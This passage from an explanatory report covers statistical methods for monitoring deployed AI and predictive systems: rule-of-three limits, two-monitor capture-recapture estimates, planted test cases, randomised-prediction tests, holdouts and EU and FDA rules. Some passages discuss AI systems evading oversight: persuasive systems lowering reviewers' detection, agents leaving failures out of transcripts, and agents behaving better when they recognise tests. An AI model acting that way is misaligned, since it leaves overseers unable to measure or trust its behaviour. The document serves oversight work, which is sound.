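The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. Reviewers who recognise 90% of failures and find none in 300 cases can put the rate below 1.1%. If a more persuasive version of the system lowers that share to 30%, they can only put the rate below 3.3%. They would not notice the drop, because they would find no failures in the 300 cases either way.

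Under the rule, reviewers need 30,000 checks without a failure to put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could still produce up to 1,000 such failures daily. That may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for advice that puts someone's life at risk. Reviewers also have to start again after each major update, because checks on the old version may not apply to the new one.

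A classifier that picks out risky cases helps reviewers find rare failures, but they can't tell from the flagged cases how many there are in total. Suppose a million conversations include 100 severe failures. The classifier flags 5,000 conversations, and reviewers who read them all find 80 of the 100. They also read a random 3,000 of the other 995,000 and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 995, could be severe failures, so the reviewers can say only that the total is between 80 and about 1,075. To bring the upper limit on missed failures below 100, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a severe failure.

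### Estimating what two monitors both missed

Overseers can estimate the number of missed failures with less effort if two monitors search for them separately. Biologists count wild animals in a similar way. They catch and mark some, release them, and check what share of a later catch is marked.

Say monitor A finds 40 failures, monitor B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. A found 12 of B's 30, or 40%. If A finds 40% of all failures and has found 40, there must be about 100 in total:

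$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the lists contain 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12, and the true total could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 140.

The estimate is right only if the monitors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a failure that A found than any other. Suppose only 50 of the 100 failures leave a trace in the system's log, and both monitors read this log. A finds 40 of the 50 and B finds 30. If they miss failures independently within those 50, they will share about 24, and the estimate becomes 40 × 30/24 = 50. Together the lists contain 46 different failures, so the overseer concludes that only 4 are missing, when 54 are.

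The calculation correctly estimated the number of failures in the log. A third monitor that reads the same log might find most of the remaining 4, but that would only make the overseer more confident. Replacing B with phone calls to a random 30% of customers would be better. If customers describe their problems accurately, the calls will uncover about 30 of the 100 failures, whether or not the log recorded them. About 12 of these will also be on A's list, so the estimate returns to 100.

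Where monitors get their data matters more than how many monitors there are. If a company has five AI models read the same agent transcript, all five will miss anything the agent left out of it.

Even separate sources do not guarantee a good estimate, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 failures are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each monitor finds 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each list then contains 40 failures. The lists share about 25, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimate is 64. An analyst can try to estimate obvious and subtle failures separately, but the formula gives no answer when two lists have no overlap, which will usually be the case with only five subtle failures on each.

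The estimate can also be too high. If A mainly finds billing mistakes and B mainly finds rude replies, they may share only 4 failures, which gives an estimate of 300. False alarms also inflate the total. If 10 of B's 30 reports are false and none of those are on A's list, the estimate should have been 40 × 20/12, or 67, instead of 100. Staff therefore have to confirm each failure before they count it. If they do, and both monitors look for the same kinds of failure, the estimate should probably be read as a minimum, because the monitors will tend to miss the same failures, which makes it too low.

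### Planted test cases

A company can also measure how well a monitor works by planting failures. For example, it adds 100 wrong answers to the material its reviewers check, and they catch 70. If the reviewers also find 35 real failures, and they catch real failures at the same rate as planted ones, there were about 50 real failures. With 100 planted cases, the reviewers' true success rate could be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so there could have been between 44 and 57 real failures.

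Planting known failures to estimate how many real ones occurred works only if the two kinds are equally hard to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted failures and find 35 real ones. The estimate is then 50 real failures, but if the reviewers catch only 35% of real failures, there were 100. Companies can easily plant failures that are too easy to catch, because the obvious source is a file of past failures, which contains only those somebody noticed. Failures discovered in other ways, such as through a lawsuit or a journalist's investigation, make better test cases, but there are fewer of them.

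Planted cases also become less useful for testing a monitor once the company has retrained it on the ones it missed. The monitor may then catch 95% of similar cases but do no better on real failures. The company therefore needs to keep some planted cases out of the monitor's training data. It also has to remove all of them from the deployed system's training data, or the next version will learn from wrong answers that the company wrote.

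Overseers can use the same idea on the system itself by mixing tasks with known answers into its ordinary work. This goes wrong if the system can recognise the tests. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the tests. The overseer will measure a rate of 1.8%. If the next version recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to 1% even though the agent's behaviour in ordinary tasks hasn't changed. This is a practical problem, because newer Claude models said more often than older ones that they were in a test when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its incident.

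A hospital can add an invented patient to its records to check whether an alert fires, but it can't use this test to find out whether the alert would have helped, because an invented patient has no outcome to measure.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Gower-Winter and Krempl designed their test with randomly assigned predictions, which they call OPAB, for the period before deployment, when an organisation is still collecting training data and has no model to withhold. It has three steps:

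1. For each case, choose a yes-or-no prediction by the equivalent of a coin toss, ignoring everything known about the case.
2. Let people act on the prediction as they normally would, and record the outcome.
3. Count the outcomes under each prediction, and use a standard test, such as chi-squared, to check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

A test with the sample size from their formula would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, an organisation needs about twice as many people. For the biased coin, that means about 2,000 per group instead of 980.

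Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on six public datasets, including medical records, loan applications and the passenger list of the *Titanic*. None was known to contain an effect of predictions on outcomes, so they added artificial ones. In some simulations, each prediction pushed cases towards one outcome or the other. In others, only wrong predictions could change an outcome, as when a patient who would have survived is wrongly predicted to die, gets palliative care and dies. They randomised predictions for a tenth of each dataset. As expected, larger samples allowed the test to detect weaker effects. Detecting the effects of wrong predictions seemed to take fewer cases.

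A positive test with coin tosses shows that predictions can change outcomes in that setting, but not how many outcomes the finished model will change. A good model is wrong much less often than a coin toss, so it changes fewer outcomes. If one wrong prediction in five changes the outcome, coin tosses, which are wrong about half the time, change about 10% of outcomes, whereas a model that is right 90% of the time changes 2%.

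Gower-Winter and Krempl also tested data without artificial effects, from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated left or right as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that they detected it only 52% of the time with samples of 100,000.

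The case shows that the calculation works on real randomised data, but it is not an example of its use on a live predictive model, because a position on a web page is not really a prediction. The researchers also checked for false alarms using samples from the women's section, and at most about 4% of the samples produced one. But they regarded that section as free of any effect because the same test had found none, so the check is somewhat circular.

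OPAB assumes that outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful and that somebody records them correctly. In policing, for example, the test could find a difference between areas with "high" and "low" forecasts even if the extra patrols changed only how many crimes the police recorded. OPAB also compares averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a bank raises the interest rate for borrowers who are predicted to default. If the higher rate makes half of them 10 percentage points more likely to default, and the other half take it as a warning and become 10 points less likely to, the average does not change and the test finds nothing. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result therefore cannot prove that predictions have no effect.

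### Repeating the test after deployment

OPAB is a single test, but monitoring has to continue for as long as a system is in use. An operator could keep assigning random predictions to a small share of cases and repeat the test every week. But each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 52 weeks is 93%. To keep the chance for the whole year at about 5%, the operator needs a significance threshold of about 0.1% for each test and roughly twice as many people each week to detect the same effect. In most settings, it probably makes more sense to test once at launch and again after each major update, and only where a wrong prediction does little damage.

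*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method from the same group, which looks for changes in the mix of cases arriving in a stream. The method divides the cases by some feature and assigns predictions in a checkerboard pattern. For example, a spam filter could label all short messages as spam and all long ones as harmless for a time, whatever they contained, and then swap the labels. If spammers send more of whatever gets through, long messages will become more common before the swap and short ones after it. A change with some other cause, such as a holiday rush, is unlikely to follow the same timetable.

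The researchers tested this in simulations, mostly with 100,000 cases per run. The method detected more effects when there was more time between swaps, because the simulated senders had longer to react. It detected fewer when an ordinary model handled a larger share of the cases, which is what a real operator would want. In runs with no effect to find, it raised a false alarm between 0 and 20% of the time, depending on the settings, although the researchers had set the threshold at 1%.

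Gower-Winter and colleagues call these false-alarm rates promising, but rates of up to a fifth would be hard to tolerate in a monitor that runs all year. They tested each stream only once, at the end, and left continuous use for later work, partly because of the problem of repeated testing.

### When the system reaches the holdout

A holdout measures a system's full effect only if the system doesn't affect the people in the holdout. On a social network it usually does, which researchers call spillover. Suppose misleading posts make up 10% of what people see, and a new ranking raises this to 20% for the 90% of users who get it. Those users share what they see, so the figure in the holdout rises too, to 16%. The company measures a difference of 4 percentage points, although the ranking's real effect on its users is 10.

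Spillover can also make a useless system look good. Imagine a hospital with 50 intensive-care beds and 1,000 patients who might need one, where half of those who get a bed survive because of it. The hospital splits the patients into two equal groups, and without an alert each group gets 25 beds. When the hospital turns the alert on for one group, staff give that group 40 beds, which leaves 10 for the holdout. The beds then save 20 people in the group with the alert and 5 in the holdout, so the alert appears to save 15 lives, even though the beds save 25 people in total with or without it.

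A common remedy is to randomise whole clinics or cities instead of individuals, so that people mostly interact with others in the same group. This costs precision because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. If each clinic has $m$ patients and the correlation between the outcomes of patients at the same clinic is $\rho$, the study needs

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With 200 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, that is about five times as many.

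A company can also measure the spillover directly by giving the new ranking to 10% of users in some randomly chosen cities and to 90% in others, then comparing only the users who did not get it. If misleading posts make up 11% of what these users see where the ranking is rare and 16% where it is common, the extra 5 points come from other people's feeds. This doesn't capture effects that reach every city at once, such as angrier posts from national politicians.

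### Slow effects and the price of a long holdout

Some effects take longer to detect than a company is willing to wait. If a recommender changes a habit by 0.1 percentage points a week, the change after four weeks is 0.4 points, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of 1 point. After a year it exceeds 5 points. Most recent feed experiments lasted between a week and five months, so they could have missed a change that slow.

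Effects can also outlast the system that caused them, as with the accounts that X users kept following. Any test that moves the same people back and forth between two versions will then understate the difference, because some of the new version's effect will remain while the old one is running.

To catch slow effects, a company can keep a small group of users on the old version for a year or more. It then has to keep maintaining software it would rather retire, and some users drop out. Say 10,000 users start in the holdout and 3,000 leave because they dislike the old version. The remaining 7,000 are unusually patient or loyal, so they no longer resemble everybody else. The usual solution is to compare everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who left. But a company often has no data on people who have stopped using its product, so it can't monitor the people the experiment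 affected most.

A larger holdout gives a more precise estimate of the system's effect, but it raises an ethical concern because more people go without the system. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a holdout of 10,000 people gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, assuming the comparison group is much larger. Under the same assumption, a holdout of 100,000 reduces the margin to 0.3 points, so about three times the precision requires withholding the system from ten times as many people. A company could rotate people through the holdout so that nobody goes without the system for long, but it could then no longer detect slow effects.

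As with hospital risk scores, a holdout becomes harder to justify once tests have shown that the system helps. An organisation should therefore decide before launch how large a benefit would end the holdout. Otherwise, people will make that decision when they already know the results and may have reasons to prefer one answer.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on monitoring after deployment, but they only partly address how a system affects the data used to monitor it. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit scoring, policing and medicine. *Article 72*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on these systems' performance "actively and systematically" throughout their lifetime, so they cannot simply wait for complaints. But it does not require them to check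 whether a system has influenced those data. It also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces that use a system, which could include the patrol records an analyst would need to find a feedback loop.

A separate article on accuracy and robustness does cover feedback loops. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must do all they can to prevent biased outputs from influencing the data the system later takes in, and must deal with any such loops that remain. This would cover crime forecasting systems that update on records from patrols sent out because of their forecasts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

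Article 15's specific rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, but a system can distort the evidence about itself without learning. A hospital alert that never changes will still look inaccurate if doctors act on it and save patients. The article's general requirement that systems be resilient to errors arising from their interaction with people might cover such cases. The article also leaves unclear whether a model that its developer retrains once a year counts as one that continues to learn.

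Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation does not explicitly postpone Article 72, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72's duty to monitor probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

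Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission must include in guidance published by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to recommend holdouts or checks on how a system affects its own data.

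The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, but its main document on monitoring them, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. The draft, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says that a device's performance may degrade in real use and advises manufacturers in general to have a plan for monitoring it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency had made finishing the document a priority for the next 12 months.

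According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA has also asked which measures and data sources work in practice, and how to include clinical outcomes and user feedback. A device can influence both the outcomes and the feedback. In August 2026, the FDA again asked for views on monitoring after release, in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026).

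Manufacturers can get the FDA's approval in advance for a plan of future changes to a device, and then make those changes without a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in August 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance's recommendations as nonbinding. If a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain an alert whenever its measured accuracy falls, an alert that helps prevent the outcomes it predicts could trigger its own retraining and then underestimate the risk of similar patients.
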